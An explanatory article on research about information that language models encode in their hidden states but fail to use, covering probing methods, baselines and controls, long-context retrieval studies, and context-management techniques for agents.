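# Information that language models encode but do not use, and whether explicit context management helps

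## What does it mean for a language model to hold information it does not use?

A language model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its internal activity contains enough information to work out the right one. Researchers find such cases with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the input from the numbers inside the model, without changing the model. This matters to engineers who build on language models, because they spend much of their effort deciding what text to give a model. If the model already holds the information but fails to use it, supplying it again may or may not help.

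### A trial with eight names

Suppose a prompt lists eight pairs, such as "baker: fold" and "pilot: scan", followed by a stretch of random text and then the words "The task for baker is:". The correct continuation is "fold", but the model continues with "scan", even though a probe that reads the model's internal state at that moment returns "fold".

This is a binding task, in which the prompt ties names to values and the model must report the value of one name. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 public models on this kind of task, with pairs drawn from 47 nouns and 25 action words. Other versions increase the competition between values. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) assigns one key several values in turn, with hundreds of filler words between them, and asks for the first value, so that the most recent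 one competes with the correct answer.

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes one token at a time. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept only words that make a single token, so the whole answer is one token. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, 24 in Pythia-1.4B and 48 in Qwen2.5-14B (the number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions). At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes on the sum, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The model uses the final hidden state at the last token, here the colon after "is", to compute a logit, or score, for every token it could write next. In the baker trial, "scan" has a higher logit than "fold". The probe's input is the hidden state at that same colon, taken from a layer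 between halfway and nine tenths of the way through the stack.

The context window is the text a model can read at once, including instructions, earlier conversation and the results of any tools it has called. Eight pairs and 64 filler tokens take up a tiny part of it, so the model could still read the baker's task throughout.

The overall results are less clear-cut than the baker trial. On the trials that a model got wrong, Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe identified the correct task about 32% of the time, averaged over the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, compared with 12.5% for picking at random among the eight listed tasks. Because a probe can be right by luck, this result describes a model's failures on average and can't establish that the model encoded the correct task in any particular one. Model size also matters a good deal. Pythia-410M answered 11% of the trials correctly,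 compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Present, decodable, used, expressed

People who say that a model "has" the baker's task may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the baker trial | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "baker: fold" stands in the prompt | Reading the prompt |
| Decodable | A probe recovers "fold" from the hidden state | Training a probe and running controls |
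| Used | The information about "fold" in the hidden state affects what the model writes | Changing the hidden state and watching the output |
| Expressed | The model writes "fold", or acts on it | Reading the output |

It is easy to show that the information is present, provided the experimenters rule out other ways the model could reach the answer. In the binding task, they draw new pairs for every trial, so the word "baker" gives no hint by itself and the model could not have learned the answer in training.

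Decodability depends on who is reading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls it a property of the reader, and the point is a fair one, since a more powerful classifier may recover from the same vector what a simpler one misses. Some researchers therefore set a stricter standard before they use the word "encode". Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied yes/no questions about which of two things causes the other, and they required a simple linear readout to pass three tests. It must recover the answer that the evidence supports. When the experimenters reverse the causal direction and keep the rest of the wording close, it must recover the reversed answer. And sham or random readouts of the same shape must do no better than chance. They then define the gap between encoding and output as a difference of two accuracies on the same items:

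Δ = Acc(probe) − Acc(output)

A large positive Δ means the probe is right much more often than the model. If Δ is near zero, this test found no mismatch, but one may still exist.

A model uses information when that information affects its behaviour. Reading the information out with a probe cannot show this, so the experimenter has to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe found and tests whether the model's behaviour suffers. Elazar and colleagues introduced it in 2021 and, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on the property it reads. The test proves little if traces of the property survive or if unrelated information is removed with it.

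In a small artificial task, probes could decode information from models' hidden states that the models barely used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, examined models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth, distances within the nesting structure, and which open bracket was on top of the stack, meaning the one that must close next. Deleting the directions that carried depth and distance made almost no difference to performance, while blocking the attention link through which the model looked back at the top bracket destroyed it. These are different kinds of intervention, so their effects are not perfectly comparable, but the deletions alone show that the models could do the task almost as well without those directions.

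A wrong answer alone doesn't show why a model failed to express information correctly. The model may have offered the wrong value from the list, or it may have offered none of the listed values and written a punctuation mark instead. Karim and colleagues count these errors separately because they suspect different causes. The chosen token also doesn't show how close the model came to choosing the right one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up to the binding study, examined the logits behind 193 wrong answers from the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. In 43 of them, the correct task ranked second among 25 candidates. In those trials, the model may have used the information about the right pair and still narrowly favored another answer. Conversely, a model that ignores the pairs altogether will sometimes name the right task by accident,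 so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the information.

For an agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a job, expressing information includes acting on it. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite a collection of 11,583 attempts by agents to fix faults in software repositories. In 27% of the failed attempts, the agent opened a file that needed changing, which put its contents in the context, but never edited it. These figures come only from the agents' behaviour, so we don't know whether anything about the needed edit was decodable. Ravulapalli and Chadha claim no causal link between these omissions and the binding errors.

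Karim and colleagues put the whole chain into information theory. Let V be the correct value, H the hidden state from which the model answers, and Y the listed value that the model scores highest. The mutual information I(V;H) measures how much knowing H reduces one's uncertainty about V. Their "routing efficiency" is the ratio

η = I(V;Y) / I(V;H)

The model computes Y from H, so Y cannot carry more information about V than H does, and η lies between 0 and 1. A low η means that the hidden state distinguishes the correct value far better than the answers do. The paper calls the numerator, I(V;Y), "used" information, but it is closer to what the table calls "expressed", because it is a statistical relation between answers and correct values, measured without intervening on the hidden state. It also does not measure whether the answers are right. With only two possible tasks, a model that always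 answered "scan" when the task was "fold", and "fold" when it was "scan", would have the highest possible I(V;Y) and an accuracy of zero.

These definitions can't settle whether a successful probe shows that a model neglected information it had, but they do show why "the model knew" is ambiguous as a description of the baker trial.

### Information in the prompt and facts in the weights

The baker's task exists only in the prompt, but the information needed to answer many questions people ask language models is stored, if anywhere, in the weights, the numbers that are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed while the model runs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, to which the answer is Oasis. When a model gets this wrong, the weights may not contain the fact,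 or they may contain it but the model can't retrieve it for a question in that form. For instance, a model can answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

In a binding task, the experimenter can see that the information is in the prompt, but nobody can find the name Oasis by looking at a model's weights. Calderon and colleagues therefore infer storage from behaviour. They show the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the name, and count the fact as encoded if the model supplies the name in more than half of its gradable attempts, either by finishing the sentence or by answering a question placed at the end of the passage. They use a stricter test for whether a fact is known, which requires the model to answer four questions about it, two in each direction and in different wordings. Their test for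 encoding doesn't require access to the model's internals, so they could use it on closed commercial models. This standard differs from the one Ding and Zhang apply to hidden states, and a fact could meet one and fail the other.

The remedies also differ. If a fact is missing from the weights, developers can train the model more, use a larger one, or put the fact in the prompt. For a fact that is stored but hard to reach, Calderon and colleagues suggest further training after the main run and letting the model reason before it answers.

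### Managing the context on purpose

Explicit context management means choosing what text the context window contains. *MEMENTO* (2026) defines it for agents as deciding what to retain, which is necessary because an agent's history grows with its task while the window stays fixed. Larger windows only postpone the problem, because models use long inputs less well. The AI company Anthropic calls the broader practice context engineering, and its *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately a model recalls information from its window as the number of tokens in it rises.

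The simplest form of context management is restating, in which a person or program copies the relevant information closer to the question. Karim and colleagues repeat the correct pair every 128 tokens throughout the filler text, which requires knowing in advance which pair is correct. When researchers supply the right information themselves, the test is called an oracle condition. It measures what restating could achieve if the selection were perfect.

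A model can also write text for its own later use, as reasoning before an answer or as notes during a long task. When Anthropic's model Claude played a Pokémon game, it kept tallies over thousands of steps, such as how many levels a creature had gained towards a target, and used its notes to continue after its context was cleared.

Compaction replaces or deletes older context so that an agent can continue within its window. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) sorts the methods into dropping text by a fixed rule, having a language model summarize it, and training a model to compress it. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, describes a rule-based version that deletes old tool results but keeps the record of each call, so that the agent can fetch the data again. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that seven have a language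 model summarize the history once it passes a set length. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

External memory avoids that loss by keeping the full record in a store outside the window and retrieving pieces when they seem relevant. The difficulty is then choosing what to retrieve, which *Slipstream* (2026) notes can be brittle when the stored fragments are noisy or resemble one another. Notes that an agent saves to a file are also external memory once they leave the window.

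The last form fits the definition only loosely, because it governs actions as well as text. A program around the model keeps a record of the task and checks each action against it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built one for procurement projects in which an agent must carry out a series of steps once each. If the agent tries to book a step that is cancelled, waiting on an unfinished step, or already done with no order to redo it, the program does not enter the booking. However, the program cannot make the agent take a right action.

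### Missing or unused

Someone has to supply information that a model lacks. Ravulapalli and colleagues contrast this with the case where a model holds the information but outputs something else. They argue that this kind of error may be detectable and repairable while the model runs. The practical question is which forms of context management help with each kind of failure.

Retrieval brings missing text back into the context window. In a case like the baker's, the text is already there, and restating it shortens the distance the model has to reach back. Notes can contain only what the model expresses, so they will omit any item that can be decoded from the model's internal states but never appears in its output. The checking program can stop a mistake whether or not the model took the record into account.

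An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why putting information in a model's prompt may not be enough to make the model act on it. An agent running on Qwen3-235B had already obtained an insurance certificate. Five turns later, the user mentioned the certificate again, with a new work-order number but no instruction to redo the step. An accurate checklist in the prompt marked the step as done. In a single reply, the agent said that the checklist marked the step as done and booked it a second time. Because the agent repeated the information, we can tell without a probe that it had reached the model.

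*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates four stages in the use of stored experience. A record may survive in the store, reach the context, enter the agent's reasoning and improve the result, but success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Most evaluations of memory test whether the agent can recall stored facts, not whether those facts affect its reasoning or improve the result.

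The evidence on these questions comes from probing and from studies of agents, and the two are seldom combined. Probing needs access to hidden states, which in practice means models whose weights are public. Those in the binding study of Ravulapalli and colleagues range from 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. Studies of agents often record only what the agent did, so they can show that a reminder or a checking program improved the outcome, but not whether the right answer was decodable beforehand.

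## How does a probe find the right answer behind a wrong one?

Ravulapalli and colleagues trained a probe to recover the correct task, such as "fold" in the baker trial, from the hidden state at the final colon. They collected hidden states from many such prompts. These states carry no labels, so the researchers paired each one with the correct task, which they knew because they had written the prompts. The probe was trained on those correct tasks, not on the model's answers.

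### Fitting the probe

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into several classes. Here the classes are the 25 action words. For each word o, the probe has a list of weights w_o, as long as the hidden state, and a constant b_o. Given a hidden state h, it computes

P(o | h) = exp(w_o · h + b_o) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where the sum runs over all 25 words. The product w_o · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. This gives every word a score, and the rest of the formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probe's answer is the word with the highest probability. Fitting means adjusting the weights until the correct words get high probabilities on the training trials. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe from fitting accidents of a small sample.

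A linear probe like this one only adds up evidence, so it can't look up a name in a list. Suppose the hidden state held the name "baker" in one part and the eight name-task pairs in another, without connecting them. The name would then add the same amount to the score of "fold" whatever the list said, so the probe could not use the name to find the matching task. If the probe succeeds, the model has most likely already connected the name to its task. A more powerful classifier might do the lookup itself, so its success would reveal less about the model.

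Ravulapalli and colleagues first fitted each probe on only 200 trials, or about eight examples per word, and then refitted on 400 after choosing a layer. A probe trained on so few examples may miss information that it would find with more, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Keeping the test trials apart

Each layer has its own hidden states, so the experimenter can train a probe at every layer and must then choose which one to use. Ravulapalli and colleagues randomly split each run's 600 trials into three equal parts. They fitted probes on the first part, chose the layer whose probe did best on the second, and computed every reported number on the third.

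Choosing the layer on the test trials would inflate the result. If a probe's true accuracy is 30% and the test contains 100 errors, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by four or five percentage points. The layer that scores best out of several dozen will tend to be one whose score was raised by chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha later excluded one of their older plots because they had chosen its layer this way. The bias can also be negligible. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained probes to detect whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the probes' scores hardly changed when the layer was chosen without the test data. The signal was strong enough that all 30 rounds of selection on their smallest model picked the same layer.

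A random split into training and test sets is safe in the binding task because each trial has freshly drawn pairs. It fails when several examples come from one source. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes this mistake in an earlier paper on the same model, where several training rows came from each source item and a random split put rows closely related to the test rows into the training data. Kirin now keeps all the answers to one question on the same side of the split, and Villuri and colleagues hold out entire logical structures for testing.

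The three parts of the binding data still share the same wording. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried a harder test on Pythia-1.4B, with six pairs and different wordings for training, selection and testing. Their probe read the final hidden state and found the correct task in 14% of 193 errors, slightly less than the one in six expected from picking a listed task at random. In another of their experiments with the same model and number of pairs, a probe at a layer they had fixed beforehand found the correct task in 95% of the errors. The experiments differed in layer as well as wording, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but the share of errors a probe can read is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up.

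### What the probe has to beat

Picking at random from 25 words would be right 4% of the time, and almost any probe looks good against that figure. A probe could be right one time in eight just by detecting which eight tasks appear in the prompt, without identifying which one belongs to the baker. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore compare their results with 1/K, where K is the number of pairs, which is 0.125 here. This comparison is strict because the probe still has to choose among all 25 words.

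The choice of baseline can change whether a probe appears to succeed. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained probes on four coding models to recover the final value of a variable in a computer program. The probes scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the 10% expected from guessing among all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times the 31% expected from picking a value already visible in the prompt.

### How often the probe is right when the model is wrong

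Failure-conditioned probe accuracy is the share of the model's wrong trials on which the probe is right. The model's accuracy on those trials is zero by definition, so the probe's accuracy has to be compared with the baseline rather than with the model's.

The measure also needs enough errors. Before running the experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues set a minimum of 30 expected errors per test, which still leaves a standard error of up to nine percentage points. Qwen2.5-14B made about four errors and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct about eleven, so they left both out. For the remaining 14 models, average probe accuracy on errors was 0.196 above the baseline, with a 95% interval from 0.101 to 0.296. They computed the interval by repeatedly resampling the models, so it reflects how much the average depends on which models they tested.

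The models differ widely:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the model's errors | Probe's accuracy when only the queried name changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | too few errors | 98% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69% | 52% | 75% |
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 65% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 64% | 71% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23% | 34% | 38% |
| Pythia-410M | 11% | 8% | 11% |

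Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B do about equally badly at the task, yet the probe recovers the correct answer almost twice as often from the smaller model's errors. The larger model may encode fewer of the pairs it gets wrong, or its probe may be worse because it has more weights to fit from the same number of trials. Across the 14 models, probe accuracy on errors tends to rise with the model's own accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.63). If that trend continues, probes may recover the correct answer most often from the errors of the two excluded models, but those models make too few errors to check.

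A second implementation that shared no analysis code with the first reproduced the basic result. It tested eight models with four pairs and no filler text, and the probes found the right answer for 47% to 80% of the models' errors, against a baseline of 25%. Ravulapalli and Chadha also report 73% for gpt-oss-20B, a larger model than any in the original study, but they have not released the code for that figure.

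The effect seems to shrink when a later instruction overwrites a pair, or when a pair holds only within a stated part of the prompt. On Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy on errors was 30.7% in the first case and 28.4% in the second, which Ravulapalli and colleagues describe as near the baseline. This is hard to check because they don't give the number of pairs in these prompts. An accuracy of 30.7% would be far above the baseline for eight pairs but close to it for three or four. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt did not help the model, which answered 22% of trials correctly with the rule and 25% without it.

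Ravulapalli and Chadha found something similar in a task about the changing contents of boxes. Probes recovered the initial contents stated in the prompt 54% to 87% of the time, but the current contents at most 29% of the time. On six models that followed a variable through short Python programs, however, probes recovered the updated value on many of the trials that the model got wrong.

### Changing only the queried name

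A probe could beat even the 1/K baseline without connecting any name to any task. If a model mostly fails when the question is about the first name in the list, a probe that always returns the first task would do well on the model's errors.

To close the loophole, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the eight pairs and their order fixed and asked about each name in turn, so the prompts about the baker and the pilot differ only in the final question. A probe that ignores the name in the question and relies on which words are present, their positions or which came last gives the same answer all eight times and is right exactly once.

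The actual probes were more accurate than the baseline on 15 of the 16 models, by 37.1 percentage points on average, and their accuracy ranged from 11% to 98%. The exception was Pythia-410M, which had the lowest probe accuracy on errors. The second implementation ran this control on four models. After the name was changed, the probe returned the new name's task 73% to 87% of the time and the old name's task 10% to 13% of the time.

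This control rules out probes that ignore the question, but it doesn't separate failed trials from successful ones. It gives 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, which hardly ever failed, so the figures evidently include trials that models got right. The evidence that the pairing is still encoded in failed trials comes from combining this control with the probe's accuracy on those trials.

### Using disagreement to detect errors

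If a probe is often right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them suggests that the model may be wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a score by taking the probability the probe assigns to its own answer and making it negative if the model answered differently. If the probe gives "fold" a probability of 0.8 and the model writes "scan", the score is −0.8.

The evaluation used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The disagreement score's AUROC was on average 0.079 higher (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126) than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits. The improvement came from comparing the probe's answer with the model's. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement, since a probe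 can be confident and right on exactly the trials where the model is wrong.

However, predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did about as well and requires no probe. The disagreement score was 0.025 higher on average, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078, which includes zero. It did better on nine models and worse on seven. The gains were large where the probe read the pairs well, as in OPT-1.3B, and the score did worst on Pythia-410M, where the probe could hardly read them. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar tie in predicting which groups of physics problems expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. Its probe scored 0.033 higher than a predictor fitted to entropy, again with an interval that includes zero.

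So entropy may be enough for someone who only wants to know when to distrust an answer. The probe also supplies a candidate for the correct answer, which Ravulapalli and colleagues use to try to correct the error.

### Testing a probe on random labels

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, not because the model encodes the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using a control task to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "run" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label.

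Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only a tenth of a point better on the real task but far better at memorizing the random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave higher selectivity than its first, despite slightly lower accuracy.

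*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later objected that the control task is unlike language, because "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another but always has the same random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. That accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a randomized model. It therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recognize individual words in the hidden states, which complicates comparisons between models.

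Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which copies would produce the right answer, and ran control tasks alongside. They report that a linear probe could tell the successful copies from the rest on all 25 tasks they tried with LLaMA 3.1 8B, and on all but one with Qwen 2.5 7B.

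Ravulapalli and colleagues report no control task with random labels. Their study needs such a control less than a study of parts of speech would, because every trial uses new pairs. A probe that memorized "fold" as the answer for "baker" would do no better on the test trials.

### Could a classifier do as well from the text alone?

In the binding task, the text alone is enough to find the right answer, since the prompt contains "baker: fold" and a few lines of code could find it every time. This doesn't undermine the result that a probe can read the pairing at the point where the model computes its answer. Text-only classifiers matter more for another common claim, that hidden states reveal whether a model's answer will be right.

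A model computes its hidden states from the text it has read and written so far, so a probe can't do better than the best possible classifier of that text, as Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Real classifiers fall short of that limit, so comparing a probe with a text classifier tests whether hidden states make the information easier to extract.

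Kirin made this comparison on Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and the probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Kirin kept only answers in which no conclusion had appeared by that point. In an earlier version, the probe read everything up to the final answer line, and an audit found that the correct conclusion had already appeared before that line in 56% of the answers.

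With that problem fixed, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote and 0.641 for a classifier based on word and letter patterns. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same question and 48 tokens, reached 0.770. With only 45 wrong answers among 412, the test was too small to show which of the two was better.

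That tie depends on which answer is graded. The model sometimes kept writing after it had answered, and Kirin had graded its last answer. With the first answer graded instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, for which Kirin also graded the first answer, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683, so much of the signal is in the visible text.

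The difficulty of the question also explains some of the probe's performance. On the second set, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as how many steps the proof needs, reached 0.681. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and DeBERTa did so in 72%.

Text-only classifiers can clearly outperform hidden-state probes. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write out logical conclusions and predicted which would be correct. Under strict grading of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers, a classifier using ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, scored 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a hidden-state probe. The wrong answers were often fragments, which are recognizable from the text alone.

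The result reversed when the model only had to judge a given conclusion with YES or NO. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.964. Word overlap between the premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of only 0.759. Part of the probe's signal was how plausible the conclusion sounded, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without the premises. Plausibility helped little with false conclusions that only swapped who did what, where the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

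In other studies, hidden states offer only a small advantage. Subhnil and colleagues tested reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. Their probe predicted correct final answers with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the text. The gap was smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the text with output probabilities and repeated samples, then added hidden states. Hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement because the identifier alone was almost enough to tell whether the model had invented it.

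Probes do better than text classifiers when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with deceptive surface cues. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

A probe's success also depends on what it tries to predict. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states added at most three percentage points to predictions of whether an answer was correct, a difference within the noise. They added 7.4 points to predictions of whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The model computes the choice between refusing and inventing, so its late hidden states have to encode that choice in some form, whereas whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model.

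## Do models miss information in the prompt that their hidden states contain?

The phrase "know but don't tell" comes from *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* by Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), who studied much longer prompts than the binding study did. They wanted to explain why language models use a passage less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt than near the beginning or end. A model might fail to find the passage, or it might find it and still answer wrongly.

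### Locating an item in a long prompt

Lu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on two tasks. In the first, the prompt lists 100 key-value pairs, and the model must give the value for a stated key. Each key and value is a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. In the second, the prompt contains 30 documents, and the model must answer a question such as who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. One document contains the answer, and the other 29 are on related subjects but lack it.

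The researchers placed the relevant item at 11 positions, from the start to the end of the list, and built 10,000 prompts for each position. They took the last token's hidden state at every layer and trained one linear probe per layer to predict which of the 11 positions held the item. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time. The pairs and documents in the test prompts did not appear in the training prompts.

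On the key-value task, the best layer's probe was almost always right, wherever the pair appeared in the prompt, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the prompt held no such key. On the document task, the best probe was less accurate but still beat the model's own answers at every position. Lu and colleagues reported whichever layer scored highest, which can inflate a result, but with 110,000 prompts chance could inflate it only slightly.

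They compared overall accuracies and did not separately score the probe on the prompts the model got wrong. This hardly matters for the key-value task, because if the probe errs on 1% of prompts and the model on 20%, the probe must be right on at least 95% of the prompts the model got wrong. The document probes were not accurate enough for the same conclusion to follow.

The layer at which information became decodable also depended on its position in the prompt. On the key-value task, probe accuracy climbed through the early layers and became perfect at layer 13, with pairs in the middle of the list becoming decodable at later layers than pairs at the ends. On the document task, probe accuracy for a document in the middle peaked at a late layer and then fell. Using prompts with 35 to 50 documents, Lu and colleagues compared the layer at which probe accuracy peaked for each position with the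 share of questions the model answered correctly. Positions with later peaks had lower answer accuracy (p < 0.00005).

Each data point is a position in the prompt, and a position in the middle could delay the search and separately make the answer worse. This result therefore doesn't show that locating the information late causes wrong answers. A better test of the cause would hold the position fixed and check whether the prompts where the model locates the information late are the ones it gets wrong.

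### Locating an item and copying it

A more basic difficulty with "know but don't tell" is that the probe and the model do different tasks. The probe picks one of 11 positions, while the model has to write out 32 random digits without error. A model that located every pair but miscopied one digit of each value would show the same large difference between the two scores. In the binding study, the probe and the model chose among the same action words, so their accuracies could be compared directly. A direct comparison here would require the model to state the pair's position or the probe to recover the value. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their limitations section, where they call knowing a document's location and being able to cite from it "distinct but connected".

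Their measurements also suggest that the two steps happen at different layers. On the document task, most positions were easiest to decode at around layer 18. The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden state directly into next-token scores, to measure the score of the correct answer's first token. That score hardly rose before layer 20. The logit lens can miss an answer that a layer encodes in another form, so this is only weak evidence for the order of the steps.

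In the key-value task, the position of the right pair can be decoded at the last token only if the model has matched the key in the question to the key in the list. When the model then gives a wrong value, the error came after the matching, probably in fetching the value or writing it out. It remains open whether the value itself could ever be decoded from the last token, which is what most readers would take "know" to mean.

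### A map the prompt never states

In these tasks, the prompt explicitly contains the answer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, instead studied information that a model has to piece together from the whole prompt. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words in a square grid and generated a random walk, moving at each step to a neighboring word. The model sees only the resulting sequence of words, but consecutive words are always neighbors in the grid, so a long enough walk determines the layout. In a simpler version, the words form a line and the prompt lists pairs of neighbors.

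Park and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model's hidden states for the words come to mirror such a layout as the walk gets longer. Lepori and colleagues replicated this on three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and on OLMo-2-13B. They needed no probe, because they measured the geometry of the hidden states directly. For each word i, they averaged its hidden states over a window of 50 tokens to get one vector h_i. Their first measure is the normalized Dirichlet energy,

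E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where both sums run over all pairs of words, and A_ij is 1 if the two words are neighbors and 0 if they are not. It gives the share of the total squared distance that lies between neighbors. A 4-by-4 grid has 24 neighboring pairs among 120, so E would be about 0.2 if the layout had no influence on the vectors, and it falls as neighbors move closer together. The other measure, distance correlation, compares how far apart two vectors are with how many steps separate their words on the grid. In general, energy fell and correlation rose as the walk went on, although for some models and layouts the structure formed early and later degraded.

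Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise they call it "inert", which in the terms of the baker trial means decodable but not used. They call a representation "flexibly deployable" if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a new task about the same grid.

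### Two tests of whether the model uses the map

In the simpler test, the model had to give a valid next word in the walk, which could be any neighbor of the last word. In the prefilled condition, the researchers placed the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to begin a reply, write an answer marker and then give the next word. The open models did this reliably in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. Their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both, with a slight advantage for the instruction condition, so a worse representation of the layout can't explain the worse answers. Extending the walk to 1,500 steps did not help.

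However, success in the prefilled condition is weak evidence that the model used the map. A model can continue a walk without representing the grid, by repeating a word that followed the current one earlier. The instruction condition may therefore have disrupted this copying without affecting any use of the map.

Copying is less useful in a harder task that Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling. The walk is followed by several examples of a rule, such as a word followed by the word two steps below it on the grid, and the model must then apply the rule to a new word. The examples are needed because a walk doesn't reveal which direction is down. The researchers put everything in a prefilled reply, so the model did not have to start a new turn before using the map. They tested each combination of model, layout and rule on 1,000 assignments of words.

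All four open models did poorly. On the 4-by-4 grid they reached about 40% with both the one-step and the two-step rule, which is only a little better than strategies that ignore the grid. With the one-step rule, the correct answer is always a neighbor of the word in question, so a model that named any neighbor it had seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time. (On the lines, where most words have only two neighbors, the same guess would be right more than half the time.) With the two-step rule, a neighbor is always wrong, but a model could guess by elimination. The 4-by-4 grid allows only eight moves under this rule, which together involve all 16 words. Six of them appear as examples and use up 12 words, and the question uses one more, so a model that picked any of the three remaining words would be right one time in three.

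### Describing the grid in words

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had encoded the layout but couldn't infer the rule. They gave each word's coordinates in the prompt, followed by the same kind of examples. Accuracy varied between models but was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid with both rules, well above chance. At least those models could infer the rule when the prompt stated the layout.

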